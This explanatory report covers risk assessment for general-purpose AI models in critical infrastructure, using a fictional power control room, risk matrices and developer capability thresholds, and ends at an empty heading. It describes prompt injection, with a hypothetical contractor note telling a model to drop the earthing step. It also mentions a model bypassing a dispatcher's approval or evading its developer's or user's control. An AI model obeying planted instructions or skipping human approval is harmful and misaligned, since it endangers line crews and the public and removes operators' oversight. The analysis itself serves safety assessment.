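# Assessing the risk of general-purpose AI models in critical infrastructure

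## What it means to put a general-purpose AI model into critical infrastructure

A general-purpose AI model is one that a company has trained on broad data and that people can use for many tasks the company did not choose. Examples include the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Critical infrastructure is the set of systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy, such as power, water, payments and hospitals. Statutes differ on exactly which systems count. Grid operators and banks already use general-purpose models in parts of their work, and anyone who wants to use one somewhere new has to judge how often it will make mistakes there and what the consequences will be.

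A fictional power distributor's control room uses a language model to draft switching orders. A switching order lists steps in sequence, such as opening a breaker, checking that the line is dead, earthing it and letting the crew begin. If we assume that the model drafts 10,000 orders a year and gets 1 in 200 wrong, 50 orders a year will be wrong. The customer service department uses the same model to draft 10,000 letters a year, with the same error rate. A wrong letter quotes last year's tariff and is corrected after the customer complains, whereas a wrong switching order can black out a hospital or leave a line live while a crew is working on it.

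Most of the 50 errors would not have that effect. The dispatcher would catch some, protective equipment would block others, and a few would be harmless misprints. How many get through depends on the distributor's control room, so nobody can find the number by testing the model on its own.

Risk depends on consequence as well as likelihood. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, likewise defines risk by the probability of an event and the size of its consequences. An electricity distributor that used a model for letters and now uses it for switching orders has raised its risk, although the model is the same. Developers' capability thresholds would not reflect this change, because they concern what a model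 can do.

### The companies and the equipment

Three kinds of company are involved in such a deployment. The developer trains the model and offers it to others. The integrator builds it into a product, here the software that turns a request for work on a line into a draft order. The operator runs the infrastructure and uses the model in it. One company can fill two of these roles, as a large utility that builds its own tools often does.

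The developer has test scores for the model but has probably never seen a switching order from this network. The integrator knows which checks its software runs on a draft. Only the operator knows which feeder serves the hospital and how many drafts a dispatcher has to read on a stormy night. In April 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, published a *Concept Note* for a risk management profile for AI in critical infrastructure. The profile would help operators tell developers and suppliers what they require, but it is still planned, so operators cannot use it yet.

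Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes. Examples include the relay that trips a breaker, the pump controller in a waterworks, and the fire controls in an office block. A wrong command in OT can have physical effects. Critical infrastructure also includes systems without OT, such as payment systems, whose failure can do great harm.

The White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) has required US agencies since 29 September 2026 to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. Recent federal papers may therefore use the new term, which covers the same technologies, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

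### Ordinary errors and attacks

An ordinary error is a wrong output that can occur without an attacker, a dangerous capability or a hostile goal. CISA and its partners list several ways such errors arise. A language model can hallucinate, which means that it produces a plausible but false statement or reading. A model can drift, which means that it becomes less accurate because the plant has changed since the training data were collected, as when the distributor adds a substation. Poor sensor data can make its outputs wrong. It can also raise false alarms, which distract the people on shift and lead them to make mistakes. Engineers usually build some randomness into a language model's output, so the same request may produce a sound order one time and a faulty one the next, and one successful trial is therefore weak evidence that the model is reliable.

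Attacks that use AI are easily confused with attacks on AI systems. In an attack that uses AI, the attacker has the model. The trade outlet ExecutiveGov, in its account of recent guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), reports that adversaries use AI to automate reconnaissance and develop exploits faster. The distributor faces this threat whether or not it installs a model, so the threat belongs in the company's security plan. An attack on an AI system targets the operator's own model. The best-known technique is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material the model will read and the model treats that text as an instruction. For example, a contractor's note attached to a work request could tell the model to leave out the earthing step. The distributor is exposed to this danger only because it installed the model, so the danger belongs in an assessment of the installation.

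Errors and attacks should be assessed separately because their likelihoods have to be estimated differently. The distributor can estimate the error rate of 1 in 200 by checking a sample of past drafts. That rate does not help predict an attack, because an attacker chooses when to strike and may well choose the night of the storm. Some remedies work for both. A dispatcher who compares each draft with the network diagram will catch a missing step whatever caused it, and CISA advises operators to cover both malicious activity and AI system failures in their incident plans.

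### Advice, drafting and direct control

How far a model's error can reach depends on how the operator uses its output. A model gives advice when it answers a question or ranks alarms and a person then decides what to do. It drafts when it writes a switching order or payment instruction that takes effect once a person approves it. It has direct control when its output reaches the equipment or the ledger without a person's approval.

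Using a model to write drafts is probably riskier than using it for advice, although a person makes the final decision in both cases. Someone who takes advice still has to work out the action step by step and may notice a gap while doing so, whereas someone who approves a draft has to notice that a step is missing from a page that looks complete. CISA gives a related warning that people who rely heavily on an AI system may miss safety information whenever the system misses it.

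The agencies are blunter about direct control. They advise operators to limit it unless a human is in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone is aware of them. They also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". The guidance is not legally binding, and it leaves a gap in cases like the control-room example. If a dispatcher approves a draft after reading it for ten seconds, the procedure records a human decision, even though the model's draft largely determined it.

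### What grid operators use

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs most of the state's transmission grid, and its staff review requests to take lines and generators out of service. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* gives one of the fuller accounts of a language model used in grid operations, describing the pilot as of mid-2025. The software company OATI had built four agents, programs that use a model to carry out steps of a task on their own. One picked out keywords from outage requests, while others searched for similar past outages or assembled nightly summaries. CAISO's operators were still testing each agent separately.

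Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that the system, named Genie, was in production a year later. CAISO coordinates reliability for much of the western United States and receives more than 500 new generation requests and 200 new transmission requests a day. Reviewing them takes about 40 hours of analysts' time. Each night, before the reviewers start work, Genie analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes. The reviewers still make the final decisions, so Genie is used mostly for advice, and partly for drafting reports.

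Khuhro is a senior vice-president at OATI, so this is the vendor's own account. He gives times but no error rate. Latitude Media reports that time was also the first measure CAISO and OATI agreed on during the pilot. Time is a sensible measure for a busy office, but an assessor cannot use it to determine how often Genie overlooks two outages that must not coincide.

Khuhro would also object to calling Genie general-purpose. He contrasts general-purpose chatbots with "energy-native" AI, using the example of a question about which outages affect "COI". A chatbot may interpret the abbreviation as "certificate of insurance", while Genie interprets it as the California-Oregon Intertie, a major transmission link. The contrast is fair for the product, but Genie runs on large language models that OATI adapted with CAISO's vocabulary and records. Neither account names those models. Adaptation corrects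 misread abbreviations but does not eliminate made-up answers. OATI's own Abhimanyu Thakur told Latitude Media that he tested the parts one at a time because AI systems can hallucinate.

Other tools openly use a general-purpose model. EPRI (2026), the power industry's research institute, has shown an assistant called Raphson that sets up and runs grid studies and can work through ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. A second tool, aLLarMa, answers plain-English questions about grid alarms and recently began to suggest basic actions. These are demonstrations and prototypes. EPRI claims that aLLarMa's design eliminates hallucinations, a much stronger claim than OATI makes for Genie, but EPRI's slides show no test of it.

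The closest real case to the control-room example is Qihang, an assistant for dispatchers at the State Grid company in Jiaxing, eastern China. Its functions include "one-click ticket generation" and the supervision of remote operations (China Daily, 2025). A dispatcher used it to handle a tripped line on the morning a typhoon made landfall in July 2025. The company says Qihang has cut the time dispatchers spend looking up information by 30% and raised the efficiency of critical operations by more than 40%. The newspaper does not explain how the company measured "efficiency", or whether a language model writes the tickets. A conventional program could fill in a template at one click, so the parallel is only suggestive.

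Researchers have gone further than operators. *Large Language Model as An Operator* (2025), funded by the State Grid Corporation of China, uses a language model to generate dispatch strategies for keeping voltage within limits on a distribution network. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) trains a model to help a utility that has shut off lines for public safety decide whether disconnecting more would relieve overloads. The model learns to imitate the answers of an optimisation program and to write its proposals as a structured list, so that other software can check them before anyone acts. Neither paper is evidence that a utility uses language models this way.

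There is little data on adoption across the industry. DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last* (2026), a conference abstract from February, describes the market-ready uses of AI at utilities until then as "low-hanging fruit" such as chatbots. The session promoted CAISO's project in a vendor-sponsored programme, so its organisers had some reason to play down competing uses. Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Utilities* (2026), which draws on a survey of 1,000 operational leaders in 19 countries, predicts that many organisations will move from pilots to production during 2026, but Cisco sells the networks such projects need.

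### Finance, hospitals and industrial plant

Finance has better data because its regulators survey firms. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents the Bank's fourth survey with the Financial Conduct Authority. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 86% of the 196 responding firms use AI, up from 75% in 2024. Generative AI accounts for 56% of the systems they reported. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported that foundation models, a closely related category, made up 17% of use cases. The apparent trebling is a rough indication at best, because the 2026 figure counts systems and the 2024 figure counts use cases. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions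 changed between the two surveys, and that the detailed findings are based on the 105 firms that answered in full.

Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Lewis Silkin reports that only 2% of respondents had given agents broad autonomy, and fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, even including planned deployments. Agents in these firms therefore commonly advise and draft but rarely have direct control. If the 2% also refers to the 105, it is about two firms. Which two would matter a good deal, because the ten largest respondents held 62% of all the AI systems that firms rated as highly material.

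Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector's 'connective tissue'* reports a higher adoption figure from a survey by Finastra, which supplies software to financial firms. The survey found that all but 1% of UK firms use AI. The regulators' 86% is safer to quote, though both surveys describe only the firms that replied.

None of these percentages applies to hospitals. The familiar use there is drafting, where software turns a recorded consultation into a clinical note and a doctor signs it. A model that answers a question about drug interactions gives advice, and one that adjusted an infusion pump would have direct control. A count of hospitals that "use AI" would combine these three uses, even though the harm from a wrong output differs greatly between them.

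The available evidence on industrial control is mostly descriptive. CISA and its partners write that predictive models, which learn from sensor data to forecast events such as equipment faults, are typically used in the layers of an industrial network closest to the machinery. Language models are typically used in the business networks above, sometimes on data that the operator has exported from operational technology (OT). The agencies do not give figures for how often either type is used.

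The only large survey of infrastructure companies concerns security work. Bridewell, which sells cyber security services, commissioned the survey of 600 security staff at UK infrastructure organisations. According to Computer Weekly's *AI makes debut in Bridewell cyber security in CNI report*, 36% of the organisations use AI to automate their response to incidents and 35% use it to hunt for threats. The figures do not separate language models from older techniques or show how many organisations use a model to operate physical equipment such as valves or breakers.

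An operator may not know whether its own site uses an AI model. CISA notes that some operational technology devices now come with AI built in, and that some of these need an internet connection to work. The agencies advise buyers to require vendors by contract to disclose AI features, and to keep the ability to switch them off. Without such terms, a waterworks could unknowingly acquire a model when it replaces a worn-out controller.

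## Calculating risk from likelihood and consequence, and where the formula fails

*Framing Risk* (2023), the first chapter of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, defines risk by probability and consequence, as CISA and its partners do. NIST is revising the framework but will probably keep this definition because it is conventional.

The definition leaves open how to combine the two quantities. Engineers often multiply them. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an online textbook, describes the result as an expected value: the probability of an undesired event, generally per year, times its consequences. When several different things can go wrong, the analyst multiplies for each scenario and adds up the results:

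Expected loss per year = (f₁ × x₁) + (f₂ × x₂) + … + (fₙ × xₙ)

Here f is the average number of times a scenario would happen each year, x is the harm it would do each time, and n is the number of scenarios.

The result is only as good as the list of scenarios. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk using such a list. For each scenario, an analyst fills in one row of a table with what can happen, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. Kaplan and Garrick define risk as the completed table, which can lead to quite different decisions than a single total would.

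### The control-room example in numbers

This calculation assumes that the model produces 50 wrong drafts a year, that the engineers who review them catch 90%, and that interlocks, devices that prevent dangerous switching steps, block 95% of the rest. Five wrong drafts a year get past the engineers, and the interlocks reduce those to 0.25 harmful events a year, or one every four years.

A customer-hour is one customer without power for one hour. Suppose 99% of harmful events are local outages of 2,000 customer-hours, such as 1,000 homes without power for two hours. The other 1% spread into blackouts of 5 million customer-hours, such as half a million customers without power for ten hours.

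| What can happen | Times a year | Customer-hours lost each time | Expected customer-hours lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local outage | 0.2475 | 2,000 | 495 |
| Wide blackout | 0.0025 | 5,000,000 | 12,500 |
| Total | 0.25 | | 12,995 |

The expected loss is about 13,000 customer-hours a year. The blackout accounts for 96% of it, although it would happen only about once in 400 years.

Customer-hours do not measure the danger to the crew. An order that leaves a line live could kill someone while every customer still has power. Kaplan and Garrick allow for several kinds of damage in one analysis, and a real distributor would need a separate column for deaths and injuries.

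### Frequency-consequence curves

A company with 6.5 local outages a year and no possibility of a blackout would also have an expected loss of 13,000 customer-hours, but no sensible manager would treat it like the distributor in the example. The company can budget for repair crews, whereas the distributor will probably see nothing unusual for decades and may then have a blackout that cuts off half a million customers. Kaplan and Garrick call "probability times consequence" a misleading definition for this reason. Aven's *Risk analysis and management. Basic concepts and principles* lists the idea that risk equals expected value among the myths of the field.

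The distributor's past records would probably not reveal the problem. The chance of at least one blackout in a ten-year period is about 2.5%. In the other 97.5% of such periods, the records would show an average loss of around 500 customer-hours a year, about one twenty-sixth of the expected figure. Managers could reasonably conclude from ten years of such records that the model was almost harmless.

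A frequency-consequence curve keeps the rare event visible. To draw one, Kaplan and Garrick sort the scenarios by severity and add up the frequencies, starting with the worst. Each point on the curve shows how often a loss of at least that size would occur. In the control room, a loss of 2,000 customer-hours or more would occur 0.25 times a year, and a loss of 5 million would occur 0.0025 times a year. With two scenarios, the curve has only two steps. A full analysis would have many more, and would usually need logarithmic scales because both frequencies and losses vary widely.

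The distributor can then draw a tolerability limit on the same chart, showing the highest frequency it will accept for each size of loss. Suppose it accepts a loss of 1,000 customer-hours or more once a year, and a loss of 1 million or more once in 1,000 years. The model passes at the lower level but fails at the higher one, because the blackout would be expected once in 400 years. If the reviewers caught 96% of wrong drafts instead of 90%, two a year would get past them, harmful events would fall to 0.1 a year, and the blackout would be expected once in 1,000 years. The original system would have met a ceiling of 15,000 customer-hours on the expected loss.

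NIST prescribes no limit for tolerable risk, because it regards tolerance as specific to the application and leaves the choice to organisations, regulators and policymakers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites a limit from aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Copying that number into a control room would be a mistake, because both the harm and the alternatives are different there.

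Kaplan and Garrick go further and argue that no risk is acceptable in isolation. A risk is worth taking only for its benefits, and only if there is no safer way to get them. The distributor should therefore compare the model with the way it writes orders now. If engineers writing by hand got 1 in 100 wrong, the model would halve the number of wrong drafts. Aven also calls it a myth that acceptance criteria contribute to a high safety standard. A company that has met its limit may stop looking for cheap improvements, but a distributor without any limit for large losses could easily overlook the blackout.

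### Risk matrices and Cox's proof

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of a formula or a curve. This is a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other, and the colour or label of each cell gives the priority of the risks in it. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, assessors can define the bands of likelihood and severity in words, such as "remote" and "severe", or in numbers, such as 1 to 10 fatalities and weighted injuries.

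*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) proves mathematically that such grids can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. A blog post, *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009), explains the argument for non-mathematicians. Ten events a year that each cause a loss of 1,000 customer-hours have the same expected loss as one event a year that causes a loss of 10,000. All the combinations of likelihood and consequence with that expected loss form a downward-sloping curve on the grid. The borders between cells are horizontal and vertical, so they can't follow the curve, and it cuts through cells. As a result, some risks in a cell will be larger than others in a neighbouring cell with a higher rating.

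Cox then set out three conditions that a matrix can still meet. The first is that every red risk must be larger than every green one. Red and green cells therefore cannot share an edge, because the curve of equal risk through the middle of that edge would leave part of the green cell riskier than part of the red one. The second is that a small increase in likelihood and severity must not move a risk straight from green to red. The third is that equal risks should share a colour as far as a grid permits. Only one way of colouring a three-by-three matrix in three colours meets all three conditions. The matrix below uses that pattern, with bands that a distributor might choose.

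| | Minor: under 10,000 customer-hours | Serious: 10,000 to 1 million | Severe: 1 to 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 1 to 10 times a year | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Occasional: once a year to once in 100 years | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Rare: less than once in 100 years | Green | Green | Green |

The control-room blackout is rare and severe, so it is rated green. An ageing transformer that fails once every two years and costs 15,000 customer-hours each time is occasional and serious, so it is rated yellow. Yet the transformer's expected loss is 7,500 customer-hours a year, compared with 12,500 for the blackout. A manager who dealt with yellow risks first would be putting the smaller expected loss ahead of the larger. The local outages are also green, the same rating as a blackout with 25 times their expected loss.

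Risk matrices perform worst when likelihood falls as severity rises, as it often does in infrastructure failures. For example, a two-by-two matrix might score likelihood and severity from 0 to 1, with the borders at 0.5, for a set of risks whose two scores always add up to 0.75. A risk scoring 0.4 and 0.35 is green because it is low on both scales, while one scoring 0.7 and 0.05 is yellow because it is high on one. The matrix therefore rates the green risk lower, even though its product is 0.14 and the yellow risk's is only 0.035. The order is wrong for every pair of green and yellow risks in the set, so ranking them at random would be more accurate.

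Practitioners do not always use the best available colouring either. The Society of Petroleum Engineers published a review of 30 oil and gas papers that promote risk matrices as best practice. According to the society's magazine, JPT, most of these papers assigned colours inconsistently, and some of their red cells were less risky than some of their yellow ones.

Risk matrices remain popular because they are simple and seem to work without data, as *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) acknowledges before criticising them. They may be good enough for sorting a long list of minor problems. A distributor that has already estimated 0.0025 blackouts a year at 5 million customer-hours each gains nothing by converting those figures into a colour. If it has no estimates, the colour is based on a guess. Wolters Kluwer, a publisher and software company, sensibly advises firms to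 stop debating whether a probability scores 3 or 4 and to spend the time on possible accidents and the controls that would prevent them.

### Why the inputs are less reliable for a language model

Cox's criticism would apply equally to pumps and electrical transformers. A language model adds a further problem because the figures used in the calculation are unstable.

An analyst can often estimate a pump's failure rate from decades of maintenance records. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) argues that advanced AI lacks such a history and that fine-tuning and new releases keep changing how a model makes decisions. It suggests thinking of a "time-varying failure surface" instead of a fixed failure rate. For example, a developer might replace the model behind an online service without telling the distributor, and the figure of 1 in 200 would then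 describe a model the distributor no longer uses. If the new model made twice as many errors, the control room would see about two a week instead of the usual one (50 a year), and it could attribute the increase to chance for a month or so.

The error rate can also differ between a test and a working control room. NIST warns that laboratory measurements may differ from the risks that emerge in operation, and that a developer's metrics may not match those of the organisation using the system. It adds that an organisation's inability to measure a risk does not mean that the risk is either high or low.

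Errors may not be independent. In the example, interlocks block 95% of the drafts that reviewers miss. That percentage could be far too high if the distributor took it from tests on wrong orders in general. An order that isolates the wrong feeder in the correct sequence looks normal to a tired engineer and may not trigger any interlock. If interlocks blocked only half of the drafts that got past review, there would be 2.5 harmful events a year, ten times the original estimate. Errors can also cluster. After the distributor renumbers a substation, the model might get every order for it wrong until someone updates the model's data. A fault in a widely used model could affect several distributors at once.

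The people who work with the model change too. After months of good drafts, reviewers may read less carefully. If they caught 80% of errors instead of 90%, twice as many would get past them and the expected loss would double, even though the model had not changed. Attackers adapt deliberately. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who learns from 100 failed attempts to get past a phishing detector and uses those lessons to design the next attempt. An analyst who treats the attempts as independent will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds.

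Finally, the table of scenarios is incomplete. Kaplan and Garrick knew this objection from the debate over nuclear reactors and proposed an extra row called "other" for unlisted scenarios. The analyst can estimate the probability of that row using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and the fact that no unlisted scenario has happened yet. For a distributor, that fact is weak evidence. Five years without a surprise are compatible, at 95% confidence, with surprises as frequent as one every 20 months. Ruling out anything more frequent than once in 1,000 years would take about 3,000 years of operation without a surprise, perhaps pooled across many sites.

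Kaplan and Garrick point out that rejecting a technology does not avoid the problem of unlisted scenarios, since the alternative has its own. They are right, but their point has less force here because the alternative is writing switching orders by hand, which distributors have done for so long that they have probably already met most of the surprises.

### Ranges, bounds and recent methods for AI

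Some critics conclude that nobody should calculate risk without strong knowledge of the probabilities and outcomes. According to *On how to conceptualise and describe risk*, Stirling called risk assessment under those conditions irrational, unscientific and potentially misleading.

Kaplan and Garrick answered a similar complaint in 1981. They use "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of confidence, and they argue that an analyst who lacks data can use only probability. This seems right for the distributor. It has to accept or reject the model even without data, and its engineers can challenge a written estimate more easily than an unspoken one. Touzet and colleagues also favour putting numbers on AI risk, but they warn that people give too much weight to numbers that look precise. The table's total of 12,995 customer-hours looks precise, but the digits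 after the first deserve little trust.

Nobody could know that exactly 1% of harmful events become blackouts, so a range represents the estimate better than a single figure. Suppose the distributor's engineers think 1% is most likely but consider anything from 0.1% to 5% plausible. The expected loss could then be as low as 1,750 customer-hours a year or as high as 63,000. Doubling the estimated loss from a local outage, by comparison, would add only about 500. Varying one input at a time like this is called sensitivity analysis. Here it shows that the distributor should study how local faults spread before spending money on better figures for small outages.

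A range can also change the average. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the formula

μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

where a and b are the lowest and highest possible values, m is the most likely one and μ is the mean. For the share of events that become blackouts, the mean is about 1.5%. The expected loss rises to roughly 19,500 customer-hours, half as much again as the calculation with 1% gave. Kaplan and Garrick would draw several frequency-consequence curves at this stage. One of them might show frequencies that the analyst is 90% confident the true values do not exceed.

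Even when nobody knows how often two safeguards fail on the same drafts, it is possible to calculate an upper limit on how many drafts get past both. Suppose a model produces 50 wrong drafts a year, of which review would catch 90% and interlocks would block 95%. Review would miss five and interlocks would miss 2.5, so at most 2.5 a year could get past both, even if every draft the interlocks missed was also missed by review. If 1% of those caused blackouts, there would be up to one blackout every 40 years on average. A distributor that cannot accept that rate needs evidence of how often both safeguards fail on the same draft, which testing each one separately will not provide.

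Murray and colleagues have built such techniques into a method for AI. They multiply the frequency with which a chain of events starts, the probability that it runs to the end and the harm that results. Experts give a range for each quantity. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly draws a value from each range and calculates the result, producing a spread of possible losses. The researchers have tested the method in depth only on cyber attacks that use AI, where they measure harm in dollars. Someone assessing ordinary errors could use the same calculation but would have to build new scenarios.

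They acknowledge two weaknesses that matter a great deal for infrastructure. Their ranges cover uncertainty about the average, so the method probably underestimates risks dominated by a few extreme events, which they recommend modelling separately. They also ignore some dependencies to keep the calculation manageable. Both weaknesses would be a problem in cases like the control-room example, where one rare event accounts for 96% of the expected loss.

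Wisakanto and colleagues adapt probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use in nuclear power and aerospace to trace sequences of failures and estimate how likely and how harmful they are. For AI, they replace exact probabilities with broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and ask assessors to document the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. These bands are about as precise as the control-room figures allow. They also bring back some of Cox's problem, because two risks in the same tenfold bands for likelihood and severity can differ almost a hundredfold in expected loss. An outside reviewer would probably learn more from the written assumptions than from the score.

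None of these methods removes the need for fixed rules. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm requirements for events they consider unacceptable. They recommend the same for AI, but concede that the opacity of current models makes it hard to guarantee anything about a model itself. A distributor can place the guarantee outside the model, in software that rejects every switching order without an earthing step. That rule would hold whether the model got 1 draft in 200 wrong or 1 in 20.

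## What developers' capability thresholds measure

Developers also set fixed rules for themselves, but these depend on what a model can do, not on how customers use it. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve developers' policies by the research non-profit METR, lists such thresholds among the components the policies share.

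Each threshold combines a test of the model, a level and a promised response. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, OpenAI runs automated tests before it releases a frontier model. These tests approximate a dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting security flaws. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that the model has reached a level. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the scores with other evidence and can ask for deeper tests. If the model reaches the High level, OpenAI promises not to release it without adequate safeguards. If it reaches the next level, Critical, OpenAI also promises to apply safeguards during development, and to halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve.

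Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes monitoring that OpenAI had already introduced for its most capable models. The monitoring examines every token, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds roughly 20% to the computing required. It would probably not warn an electricity distributor using Astra that a switching order named the wrong feeder.

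The tests measure the most a model can do. OpenAI tests versions that almost never refuse, at the highest settings and with the best supporting software, and still treats the result as a lower bound. An electricity distributor instead needs to know how often the model gets a routine task wrong in the distributor's own set-up. A model that can break into a well-defended network might still leave the earthing step out of some switching orders.

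Test scores alone do not determine whether a model has reached a threshold, even for the abilities developers care about most. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like.

### Domains and promised responses

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) cover many of the same topics as OpenAI's document, including the risk from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend.

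| Developer | What the thresholds cover | Response when a model reaches one |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyber attacks; AI that speeds up AI research | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical |
| Anthropic | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research in key fields | Protections that Anthropic plans for itself, and often stricter ones that it recommends to the whole industry |
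| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Security and deployment safeguards, then an assessment of the remaining risk |

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Anthropic now says that it cannot follow its industry-wide recommendations alone. It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. OpenAI's text may also change soon, since Constantin reports that the company announced a rewrite in August 2026.

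### The control-room example under each framework

If the distributor moves its model from customer letters to switching orders, or raises the number of orders from 10,000 a year to 50,000, the model's scores on the developers' tests stay the same because the model has not changed.

The wide blackout in the control-room example would be too small to count as severe harm under OpenAI's framework, which defines it as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The blackout amounts to 5 million customer-hours without power, so customers would have to lose an average of $40,000 per hour for the damage to reach even $200 billion. OpenAI also tracks only "net new" harms, meaning those that nobody could have caused at the same scale or cost with the tools of about 2021. A blackout caused by a faulty switching order would not be net new, because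 engineers were writing such orders long before then.

One clause, in OpenAI's framework, does concern deployment. The framework can apply again after "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model", such as enabling fine-tuning, releasing the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or adding significant features. OpenAI itself would make these changes, and the clause applies only if the new deployment has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards do not address. Using a model to write more switching orders would not trigger the clause, because it does not give the model that chance.

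OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) goes a little further, describing checks on whether protections are sufficient for a model's "capabilities and access". Access could matter in critical infrastructure even if the model gained no new capabilities. But the checks it describes are for OpenAI's own research, internal use and release, and an electricity distributor would decide to use the model for switching orders only after all of them.

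Anthropic comes closest to including a model's use in its thresholds. Its table has a column headed "Capability or usage threshold", and one row covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. If a model already had a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge, growing reliance on it could trigger this threshold without any new ability. The row also covers inadvertent sabotage by the system.

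The sabotage must, however, make a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. A ten-hour regional blackout would fall far short of that. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to AI systems used inside AI companies, and perhaps later to those in government and other high-stakes settings. A model that controlled many national grids at once might qualify, but a drafting tool used by one distributor would not. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) likewise treats catastrophic harm as less likely through customers' use than through the company's own use.

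Google DeepMind has the simplest rule. It deems a model's risk acceptable for deployment if the model reaches none of the company's capability levels. It considers a full reassessment of a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. The distributor is using the same version for a different job, so nothing in the rule prompts a reassessment. In April 2026 the company added lower levels for "significant" risks, but these also measure ability.

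Once a model has reached a misuse level, Google DeepMind considers the scope of the deployment and the frequency and severity of related events when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient. It also tries to learn from incidents after release, within the risk domains it tracks. A series of wrong switching orders would fall outside those domains unless someone had misused the model or the model had acted on goals of its own.

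A developer can also cross a threshold while the risk in the control room stays the same. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November filing in which Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for AI research. That threshold concerns a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and Anthropic relied on what it expects from future models, so the determination did not change the quality of any switching order.

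### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53 (2025), sets a much lower threshold for the size of the harm. As enacted, it defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

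The definition also limits how the harm can come about. The model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

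If the blackout hits a hospital and 60 people die, that is enough deaths for the Act. But a model that drafts a wrong order for a dispatcher to approve has done none of the things on the list. Giving the model direct control would remove the human oversight, but an engineer's honest mistake would not normally be murder or assault, so the same mistake by a model should not qualify either. So an ordinary error that causes a blackout appears to fall outside the definition, however many people die.

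The answer could change if the model bypassed the dispatcher's approval in order to finish a job. That would no longer be an ordinary error, and it might count as evading the user's control.

Companies handle the Act separately from their main frameworks. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves statutory definitions to other compliance documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, based on its Preparedness Framework, to cover SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. GovAI notes that company policies like these served as a foundation for SB 53, which helps explain why the law and the policies overlap. Such policies were also a foundation for the EU AI Act, though its test of systemic risk also includes a model's reach.

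### The developers' case for thresholds

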